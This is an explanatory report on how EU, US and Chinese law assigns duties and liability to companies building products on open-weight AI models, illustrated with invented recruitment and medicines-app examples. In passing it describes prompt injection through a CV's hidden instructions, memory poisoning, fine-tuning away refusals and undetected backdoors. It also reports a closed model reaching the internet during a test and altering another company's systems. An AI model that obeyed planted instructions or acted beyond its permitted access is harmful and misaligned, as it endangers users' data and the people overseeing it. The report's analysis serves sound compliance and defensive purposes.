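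These are good reasons to spare the recruitment firm from writing a training summary. They don't answer the objection, because removing refusals takes little training but makes a large difference. The guidelines leave some room, since the one-third figure is only an indicator and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. A company that removed the safeguards from one of the most advanced models might meet that test with very little computation. However, the European Commission's FAQ describes the figure as if it were the whole test. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

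The Commission's reasoning also suggests that the original developers of the most advanced models should deal with small changes to them. The Commission makes large-scale modifiers responsible partly because the original developer can't foresee the new risks they create. But a developer can easily foresee that somebody will fine-tune away its model's refusals, so it should include this possibility in its own risk assessment. Providers of less advanced models have no duty to make such an assessment.

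Fine-tuning can give a model different biases and risks. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Act doesn't make clear who has to record them when the modification falls below the threshold. Orrick reads the guidelines as leaving this to the original provider, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. But modifiers have no duty to tell the provider what they changed. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require reports and allow audits, but notes that such terms could make an open-source developer lose its exemption. The terms would also be hard to apply to a public download, because the developer doesn't know who the modifiers are.

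### The recruitment assistant as a high-risk system

The rules for AI systems, meaning finished products, depend mainly on the system's purpose. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The exception for narrow procedural tasks never covers a system that profiles people, and ranking candidates by their CVs is a form of profiling. Publishing the assistant as open source wouldn't exempt it either, because the Act's open-source exemption excludes high-risk systems.

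The firm is the provider of this high-risk system, even though another company trained the model, because it develops the assistant and sells it under its own name. The agencies are deployers and have fewer duties.

| Subject | The firm, as provider | The agency, as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify and reduce risks throughout the product's life | Follow the instructions for use |
| Data | Check that training and test data are suitable, and look for bias | Supply relevant data, as far as it controls the input |
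| Records | Build in automatic logging and write technical documentation | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the product so that people can understand and override it | Give this task to trained staff with the authority to do it |
| Performance | Achieve suitable accuracy and protect against attacks | Monitor the product and tell the firm about serious incidents |
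| Openness | Assess the product against the rules and register it | Tell candidates that it uses such a system |

The firm can carry out the assessment without an outside inspector. Several of its duties correspond to functions, such as logging and human approval, that a hosted service performs and downloaded model weights lack. The firm will no longer be able to omit these functions from a high-risk product.

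Because the Act classifies systems by purpose, many agents with similar technical risks fall outside the high-risk category. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. If a firm used the same weights, memory and email tools to answer a sales team's messages, few of these duties would apply, although the agent would be just as vulnerable to memory poisoning. They also argue that agents widen existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers.

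### What Article 25 adds

Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. An agency that set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants would take on all the duties in the firm's column.

The chatbot's original provider would then have to help the agency comply. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A provider can avoid the duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so most chatbot companies have a reason to include that statement in their terms.

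Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a part of it. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The European Union added AI models to the list of parts in 2026. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, except for suppliers of general-purpose models. The author of an open-source memory component therefore doesn't need an agreement with the firm, but Google apparently would need one if the firm built its assistant on Gemma 4.

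This duty is hard to reconcile with the open-source exemption for models, under which Google doesn't have to give integrators documentation. Google still seems to need an agreement about information with every integrator that builds a high-risk product. It is unclear how a developer could make agreements with thousands of companies it has never heard of. A standard document attached to the download might be enough, and the Act allows the AI Office to recommend model contract terms. A developer could also argue that it doesn't "supply" a company that only downloads a public file. The amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, so developers and integrators would both benefit from an official answer before the duty takes effect.

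### What changed in 2026

The high-risk duties, including those in Article 25, were due to apply to recruitment systems from 2 August 2026, but the amendments moved this to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

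If the firm starts selling the assistant before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design afterwards, the high-risk duties won't apply, even when it sells the same version to new customers. A version intended for public employment offices would still have to comply by 2 August 2030. The firm therefore has a reason to keep an old design, because replacing the model with a safer one could count as a significant change and bring in all the duties at once.

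The amendments also let companies use data that EU law specially protects, such as data about ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias in any AI system or model. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. They must secure the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards. The firm should therefore start with altered CVs and use real candidates' data only to find bias that altered CVs can't reveal, such as bias through postcodes.

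Since 2 August 2026, providers of new systems have had to add software-detectable marks to the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. Providers of systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026. Downloaded weights normally produce unmarked text, so the integrator has to add the marks unless an exception applies, such as the one for routine editing.

Since 2 December, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to generate such images, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get them without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union included open-source releases among the circumstances that affect what a provider must do when people get around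 its safeguards. It didn't specify whether a few minutes of fine-tuning is a "significant" modification, which could decide whether the maker of an open image generator has broken the law.

Which authority supervises a system depends on who made the model and the product. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone now supervises most systems in which both come from the same company or group. Amazon's Kiro running on Ergo would be an example. The recruitment assistant combines one company's model with another's product, so a national authority would supervise the assistant and the AI Office would supervise the model. If the assistant ranked people unfairly because of the model's original training, the two authorities would have to work together to establish that cause.

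### Security duties for products

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", which include software as well as devices. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Jason, 2026) summarises the Commission's explanation that these products can include downloadable applications and components that a company distributes separately. The explanation generally excludes standalone online services, unless a covered product depends on them to process data.

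The recruitment assistant is therefore probably outside the Act if agencies use it only through a web browser. If the firm installs it on an agency's own server, or gives recruiters an application to download, the firm becomes a manufacturer. Keeping CVs on the customer's own computers therefore adds legal duties. Using a hosted model wouldn't avoid these duties. *AI in every product*, a guide by the law firm CMS, concludes that the choice between an online interface and an open-source model makes little legal difference.

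Manufacturers must exercise due diligence over components from other companies, including free ones. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ* explains that an integrated component counts as part of the product. For the assistant, due diligence would reasonably include checking signatures, comparing the chat template with the original and following security notices for the serving software. From December 2027, manufacturers also need a list of the main software components and normally have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years. The developer of a product's AI model may stop correcting it before those five years end.

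The Act sets lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. They must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face fines. A foundation that maintains a popular serving program could be a steward. A developer that earns money from its model is less likely to be one. Hosting other people's files doesn't by itself make a repository a manufacturer.

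It is unsettled whether weights published on their own are a product. The Act defines software as a part of an information system that consists of computer code. Weights are only numbers, which suggests that they are data. But they determine what the product does, and many releases include a chat template or loading program that is clearly code. The answer matters more to developers than to integrators, because an integrator such as the recruitment firm has to consider the security of the weights as part of any covered product it puts them into.

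The reporting duties have been in force since 11 September 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that they cover products already on the market, so an early release date doesn't exempt the firm. A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe security incident has occurred. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours.

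It is hard to apply these rules to prompt injection, because the firm knows before selling the product that some hidden instructions are likely to work. If an applicant's CV made an installed copy of the assistant email other candidates' files to a stranger, an attacker would have exploited a weakness in the product, and the firm would be wise to report it. It is less clear whether the firm must report every CV with a hidden sentence asking for a better ranking. The Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance in July 2026, but the guidance isn't binding.

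Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements also meets the AI Act's security requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them.

### Who is responsible for personal data in memory

The AI Act amendments leave the GDPR unchanged apart from the rules on testing for bias. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR itself in November 2025, so companies should check the current text before relying on the details.

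Under the GDPR, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. An agency that uses the assistant to remember candidates is normally the controller. The firm that stores the memories is its processor and needs a contract setting out what it may do with them. A host that runs the model for the firm would be another processor. The model's developer has neither role if it never receives the data, and the same is true of the author of a memory component that the firm runs itself.

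The firm's role changes if it makes the important decisions. In the example, it fine-tuned its model on CVs and recruiters' notes to improve a product it sells to everyone. That purpose is the firm's own, so it is a controller for the fine-tuning and needs its own legal basis. The firm and the agencies may also be joint controllers for the memory if the firm decides which facts about candidates to keep and for how long, and agencies can't change this. Settings that let each agency choose what to store and when to delete it therefore matter legally as well as practically.

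Candidates can ask the agency for a copy of their data, including what the assistant has stored about them. In the example of the false line in a CV, the man with the valid forklift certificate could use this right to discover that his file lists it as out of date. He could then require the agency to correct the file, but he would have to suspect a problem before making the request.

They can also ask for erasure, for instance when the agency no longer needs the data. The agency normally has a month to respond. It may keep what it needs for legal claims, such as records that would help it defend against an accusation of discrimination. It must delete everything else, whether a record is labelled a memory, a summary or an embedding. A deleted note that survives in a history table, as happened with mem0, is still personal data. The agency has to answer the request, but only the firm can find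 all the copies, so their contract should require the firm to find them within a fixed time.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that significantly affect people and involve no human judgement. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can be such a decision if another company relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to the assistant's ranking. If recruiters always reject whoever comes last, requiring them to click a button first may not count as human judgement.

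### Personal data in the weights

Erasure is much harder if a model has memorised personal data during training, because no single weight holds a particular fact. The recruitment firm can't repeat the developer's original training, but it could remove a candidate's CV from its own fine-tuning data and repeat the fine-tuning, which is affordable for a small model. Removing names and other identifying details from the data before fine-tuning would avoid the problem.

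The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting or otherwise obtaining personal data about the people in the training data is insignificant, given all the means somebody is reasonably likely to use. This is harder to show for open weights, since anybody can download them and try to extract the data for as long as they like.

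The Board also considered a company that deploys a model someone else trained unlawfully. If the model is anonymous, the unlawful training doesn't affect its later use. If it still contains personal data, the company should make an appropriate assessment before deploying it. The assessment should cover where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found that the developer broke the law. It should be more thorough when the risk to people is greater. A developer's declaration that it complied is useful evidence but isn't conclusive.

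The recruitment firm will struggle to do this well, because an exempt open-source developer doesn't have to give it documentation. The firm can read the public summary of the training content, search for decisions against the developer, and test whether the model reveals details about real people. It should keep a record of these checks, since the GDPR requires companies to be able to show how they complied.

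Authorities can act against a developer without affecting copies of its model. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered two DeepSeek companies to stop processing Italian users' data. The order concerned DeepSeek's own service, and the weights stayed on public repositories. Every company that runs the weights on its own servers has to make sure its use of personal data is lawful.

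## How do the United States and China divide the duties?

American states have some laws for developers of the very largest models and others for particular uses of AI. China puts most duties on whoever offers an AI service to the public, even if another company trained the model. Neither country has a single law like the EU's AI Act, which assigns duties along the whole chain, from a model's developer to the company that uses the finished product.

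### State laws on the largest models

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Few open-weight models are likely to reach this threshold. By the same formula as under the EU rules, Kimi K3 would have to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach it, although the formula leaves out some kinds of later training that count towards the total.

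| Duty under SB 53 | Any frontier developer | Frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Yes | Yes, with summaries of its risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from its own internal use | No | Yes |

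Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to a California Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular safety standard. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

The law has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits a public download. But some of its duties have little effect after a release. The security plan has to protect only unreleased weights. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, but they rarely discover what happens to a downloaded copy. One type of incident is an unauthorized modification of the weights that leads to death or injury, and an open licence normally authorizes everyone to modify them.

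SB 53 gives integrators no duties. Fine-tuning a frontier model doesn't make the recruitment firm a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. The law also gives integrators little help. The transparency report must list the model's intended uses, languages, types of output and restrictions on use, and give a way to contact the developer. It doesn't have to describe the training data or explain how to build the model into a product. An integrator that learns of a serious incident can report it to California's Office of Emergency Services as a member of the public.

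New York's RAISE Act is similar but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act also has two tiers, with the heaviest duties for large frontier developers, according to Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that it covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. A foreign developer could therefore fall under it. Unlike California's law, the act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Those rules could eventually require more of developers than the statute does. The act doesn't regulate deployers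 or ordinary users as a separate class, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*.

The federal government opposes many such laws. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply unless a court blocks the law or Congress overrides it.

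### State laws on the finished product

California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in autumn 2025, including SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Several of the other laws matter more to integrators than SB 53 because they apply regardless of who made the model.

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has regulated the "operator" of a companion chatbot, the company that makes it available to users. The operator must tell users they are talking to software if they could reasonably think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. For users it knows to be minors, it must also give regular reminders to take a break and take measures against sexual content. People harmed by a violation can sue. A similar New York law has been in force since November 2025. A company that builds a companion on downloaded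 weights has to provide these safeguards itself, including the detection of suicidal messages. California's law does not cover the recruitment assistant, because it excludes tools that businesses use only for their own work.

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. A company that fine-tunes a system also counts as a developer if its changes materially affect the system's performance. The recruitment firm could describe its own CVs and recruiters' notes, but it would know little about the data used to train the original weights. The law covers systems for use by members of the public, so a product sold only to agencies may be exempt.

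California also regulates sites that offer model weights for download. Starting in January 2027, AB 853, passed in 2025, bars these sites from knowingly providing generative systems that lack the state's required hidden labels. The labels are for images, video and audio, so the rule matters little for a product that writes only text.

Employment rules affect the recruitment assistant most. California's civil rights regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025. They prohibit employers from using these systems in ways that discriminate, and a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf can count as the employer's agent. Employers must keep the system's data for four years. If an applicant complains, evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to the case. The firm's comparison of CVs that differ only in a name would therefore have legal value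 in California if the firm kept the results and acted on them.

Other places have different requirements:

- Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for race or other protected characteristics. Employers must also notify applicants that they use AI.
- New York City has required a yearly independent bias audit of many automated hiring tools since 2023. Employers and agencies must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.
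- Colorado passed a broader law on high-stakes decisions in 2024 but then postponed it, so a firm that sells there should check the current text.

These rules apply whether or not the weights are open, but an integrator that uses open weights has fewer places to get the evidence it needs. For example, an auditor in New York City will want to know how the tool selects people, and only the firm that fine-tuned the model can provide results for that version.

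### The federal position

No U.S. federal law sets special duties for companies that build on open weights, but general laws still apply. Federal law bans discrimination in hiring whatever tool the employer uses, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that advertises without evidence that its product is unbiased.

The federal government also runs a voluntary safety review for AI models, but little public information exists about it. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the programme "apparently excludes" open-weight models, whether American or Chinese. An integrator therefore cannot assume that the government examined an open-weight model before its release. CAISI does test some open models, but usually after their release.

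Meta's models show how odd this division can be. During a security test, the closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would apparently put it outside the review. MacCarthy argues that the reasons for reviewing the closed version also apply to the open one.

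Most integrators don't remove safeguards on purpose, and they would benefit from knowing how the original open weights performed in an independent test. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to the usual objection that reviewing open weights is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or by training another model on their output. That reply is only partly convincing, since the operator of a closed model can watch for both and suspend the customer's account.

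The exclusion followed a dispute in the summer of 2026 over Chinese models. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions to retaliate for what they saw as the copying of American models' abilities. NVIDIA and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned against restrictions. MacCarthy agrees with them that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but he wants to ban individual models that fail a safety assessment.

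Critics say a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies, because others could still download the files abroad. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and American law can reach both. His argument is stronger for large models than for small ones. Few companies can run Kimi K3 without a host, but the recruitment firm's model fits on one server and could remain there after every American site had removed it. If the ban covered use, the firm would still have to stop using the model, then fine-tune and test a replacement.

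Some narrower restrictions already exist. New York and Texas, for example, banned DeepSeek from government devices in 2025. A firm hoping to sell to public employment offices should check such rules before choosing a model.

Hosted American models carry a legal risk too. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. Nobody could have switched off downloaded weights this way. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if the government applies them at the right points.

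NIST's March 2026 report, AI 800-4, discusses the difficulties of monitoring deployed AI systems, from checking that a system still works as intended to detecting attacks on it. The report creates no duties, but an integrator could use it to plan its own monitoring.

### China's binding rules

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other authorities. The measures apply to companies that use generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

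A developer that only publishes weights therefore doesn't appear to be a provider under the measures, although most Chinese developers also run public services that are covered. An integrator that downloads the weights and offers the public a chatbot is a provider with its own duties:

- **Content.** The provider is responsible for what the service generates, as if it had produced the content itself. If it finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities.
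- **Data.** The provider must use data and base models from lawful sources. This covers fine-tuning data as well as the data for original training.
- **Users.** The provider must protect what users enter, handle complaints and act against users who break the law.
- **Filing.** A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it opens to the public. Officials interpret this category broadly.
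- **Inspection.** If the authorities ask, the provider must explain the source, size and type of the training data and how the algorithm works.

To meet the inspection duty, an integrator that uses another company's weights has to ask the developer for most of this information.

China's filing rules also make it harder to offer a product built on downloaded weights than one that calls a hosted model. A company whose product only calls a model already on file can usually complete a simpler registration with the local internet regulator, but one that fine-tunes its own copy should expect the full process. In 2024, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, instructed providers in its technical requirements to build only on base models already on file. This would make it difficult to use Google's Gemma 4 in a service offered to the public in China, even though the licence permits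 it.

The same requirements included tests of the finished service. The provider had to prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Since fine-tuning can weaken refusals, an integrator can't rely on the original developer's results to pass. The refusals must also cover political content that is illegal in China, which an American developer's safety training would not normally include. TC260's requirements later became a national standard. It is formally voluntary, but a company that ignores it will find it hard to complete the filing.

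Since September 2025, separate Chinese rules have required providers to label AI-generated content with hidden information in the file and, in many cases, a visible notice. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies to products whether or not they serve the public. It makes a distinction similar to the GDPR's between controllers and processors.

### TC260's guidance

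TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes it in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) as a yardstick that regulators can use to supervise companies. An integrator that ignores it may therefore have trouble with regulators even if it breaks no law.

The framework calls for separate responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users. It has separate guidelines for developing models, building applications, running them and using them. The recruitment firm would need to read at least the guidelines on building and running applications and, because it fine-tunes the model, those on developing models.

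TC260 lists the familiar weaknesses of open models: people can remove their safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy at once. It also criticises closed models because only the developer designs the safeguards, so outsiders can't easily check them and users can't adapt them. Its framework also covers risks from an agent's memory and treats tampering with that memory as a form of data poisoning.

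TC260 has been concerned with open-source communities since at least the previous version, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as partly a response to the worldwide spread of open models. The 2025 version included measures on open-source and supply-chain security, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The interviewer in 华侨网's article says version 3.0 strengthens these measures and identifies prohibited conduct in downloading and using open models. This extends the guidance beyond those who publish a model to those who build on it. But a prohibition in a voluntary framework has legal force only if a law also contains it.

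Chinese officials acknowledge that the means of checking compliance are incomplete. Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre said in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safeguards. Integrators are therefore responsible for risks that even the regulator's specialists can't yet test for routinely. China Policy sees a broader tension in Beijing's approach, because open source works through loose international cooperation while the government is moving towards domestic control and common standards.

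DeepSeek's own policy on when to withhold weights appeared on its website on 3 December and was gone the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). Copies that users saved describe tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek would run these tests without the filters of its hosted service.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Consequence for publishing the weights |
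|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best existing open-weight model | Allowed after a routine assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the leading models overall | DeepSeek must first analyse whether the model crosses a safety "red line" |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading models | Not allowed unless the analysis shows an adequate safety margin |

These levels depend on what other developers have released. If a competitor published a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. This makes some sense, since a weaker model adds little to what criminals can already download. But an integrator's product can cause harm however many similar models exist. DeepSeek would also have recorded the safety margin internally, so integrators might never have seen it. The policy is no longer on the website, so they have no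 published commitment to rely on.

### The recruitment assistant in California and China

Suppose the firm sells the assistant to one agency in Los Angeles and another in Shanghai. Recruiters use it to rank applicants, and the Shanghai agency also wants a version that answers candidates' questions on its website.

In California, the small model is far below the SB 53 threshold, so its developer has no duties under that law. The agency is responsible for avoiding discrimination, and the firm may share this responsibility if it counts as an agent. From January 2027, state privacy rules require larger businesses to tell candidates beforehand if software will make hiring decisions without real human involvement, and to explain the decision on request. These duties don't apply if recruiters understand the rankings, consider other information and have the authority to overrule the assistant.

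In Shanghai, the version for recruiters is probably outside the generative AI measures because the public can't use it, although the boundary is unclear for products that one business sells to another. The website version serves the public, so the firm and the agency would have to settle which of them is the provider, preferably in their contract and after asking the local regulator. The provider would have to deal with the filing, content and labelling rules. If the firm keeps Chinese candidates' CVs on a server abroad, it must also follow China's rules on sending personal data out of the country.

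| Actor | Authority in California | Authority in China |
|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services, but only for frontier models | Cyberspace Administration, for any public service of its own |
| Recruitment firm | Civil Rights Department, if it acts as an employer's agent | Cyberspace Administration and its Shanghai office, for the public version and for data security |
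| Agency | Civil Rights Department; California Privacy Protection Agency, if the privacy rules cover it | Shanghai's human resources authority, for its recruitment licence; Cyberspace Administration, for candidates' data |

A rejected candidate in Los Angeles can complain to the Civil Rights Department without knowing which model the assistant uses. In Shanghai, a rejected candidate can ask the agency to explain an automated decision that significantly affects them, and can refuse such a decision if software alone made it.

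## Who is liable when a product built on released weights causes harm?

A regulator can fine a company or order it to change its product, but a person who wants compensation usually has to bring a claim in court. Much of the relevant law deals with physical injury, which the recruitment assistant is unlikely to cause, so this section uses a second invented example. A small company fine-tunes an open-weight model on conversations about medicines and sells an app, built on that model, that reminds patients what to take and answers their questions. Marta, who takes a blood thinner, asks the app whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. The app tells her it's safe, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding. She takes it and ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

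### Strict liability, negligence and recourse

In a negligence claim, Marta has to show that a company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and injured her as a result. The company can't easily defend itself by saying that AI is unpredictable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company needs to have been able to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. Anyone could predict that an app about medicines would sometimes give a dangerous answer, even though nobody could have predicted the one Marta got.

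Under strict liability, Marta has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove carelessness, so a careful company can still lose. But Wagner (2024) points out in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* that deciding whether a product is defective involves much of the same analysis as deciding whether its maker was negligent.

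If the app company compensates Marta for harm caused by a fault in the original weights, it may seek recourse, which means trying to recover the money from the model's developer. Marta has no stake in that dispute, but the outcome could decide whether a small company survives.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that first go on the market or into use from that date. Nearly every model in use today came out earlier, so a developer could argue that the old rules still govern its weights, even inside an app that goes on sale in 2027. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product under those rules.

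The new directive makes clear that software is a product, whether customers install it or use it online, so the app company can't avoid liability by offering its app only through a browser. The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, even for their own use, or sells it under their own name. A hospital that builds an assistant on downloaded weights for its own patients could therefore be liable like any seller.

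The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and Marta can claim the full amount from either. If the component's maker is outside the EU, she can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A developer in China may have neither, in which case her most realistic option is to claim from the app company.

Licence disclaimers don't affect Marta's claim, because the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) doesn't let a contract limit liability towards an injured person. Warnings help a manufacturer only a little. According to the directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A model card that advises against medical use would therefore be relevant, but not a complete defence.

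### Proving the defect

Marta can't see how the app works, so the directive lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, once she has shown that her claim is plausible. The company only has to disclose evidence it has. The app company never had the developer's training data, so Marta would have to sue the developer as well to get it.

The court also presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

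- The company doesn't disclose evidence that it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. A product without legally required logging is one example.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, and Marta shows that a defect is likely.

Complexity can also lead the court to presume that the defect caused the injury. Marta wouldn't have to explain how the model works internally to benefit from this rule. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

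In *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024), Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, calls the rule on complexity a "loose cannon" because nobody can predict how national courts will apply it. Bertuzzi expects defects to be easier to prove in applications than in models, because the AI Act has stricter safety rules for applications. But lawmakers have since postponed many of those rules until December 2027 or later, so for now claimants will get less help from them.

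The app company might also argue that the app gave Marta information, and that information isn't a product. In its 2021 *Krone* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper with wrong health advice was not a defective product. Wagner thinks the same should apply to a phone app that gives wrong advice about edible mushrooms. If courts agree, many liability claims over chatbots could fail.

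There are good replies to this argument. The recitals list AI systems as software and discuss how people injured by them can prove their claims. Bertuzzi notes that the newspaper case was much simpler and didn't involve a component. A medicines app also calculates its answer from the patient's records, whereas a newspaper prints the same text for everybody. Marta would still be wise to focus her claim on the app's failure to check her list of medicines rather than on the sentence it generated.

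### Updates, modifications and attacks

Manufacturers are normally not liable for defects that appear after a product leaves their control. Wagner describes the principle behind the directive as "liability follows control". A manufacturer that can still supply updates keeps control, so it remains liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. The app company clearly keeps control in this sense, because it runs its own server and can change the app at any time.

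It is less clear when a model's developer is liable. The developer can publish corrected weights, so in a literal sense it can still supply updates. Bertuzzi reports that a model that still receives updates would count as under its developer's control. But the recitals exclude liability where installing the update is beyond the manufacturer's control. A developer that published a correction could rely on this exclusion if the app company never installed it. A developer that found a dangerous fault and published nothing would have a weaker defence.

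The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform objected to the whole concept of control, telling Bertuzzi that it doesn't account for how software keeps developing and how much depends on the way people use it. This objection is stronger for downloaded weights than for a hosted model, which the operator can correct for every customer.

A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer itself. If product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Fine-tuning a general model to give advice on medicines might qualify, although the model's developer surely foresaw some kind of fine-tuning.

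This rule makes little difference to the app company, which is the manufacturer of its app anyway. It matters more to a business that fine-tunes models and sells them to others. That business can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product it didn't affect, as a garage that replaces a car's brakes can show that it never touched the steering. But fine-tuning often changes weights throughout the model, so the business may be unable to point to any unaffected part.

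The manufacturer also remains responsible when a product has persistent memory. Courts have to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, and under the recitals, a company that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour is liable for the resulting harm. An attack by a third party doesn't reduce the company's liability if the product was defective, for example because of a security flaw. Marta's negligence could reduce it, for instance if she ignored a clear warning from her doctor.

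Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. A hidden backdoor might meet this test if no known method could find it, but prompt injection would not, because it is already well known. Member states can remove this defence for particular kinds of product.

### Are free weights outside the directive?

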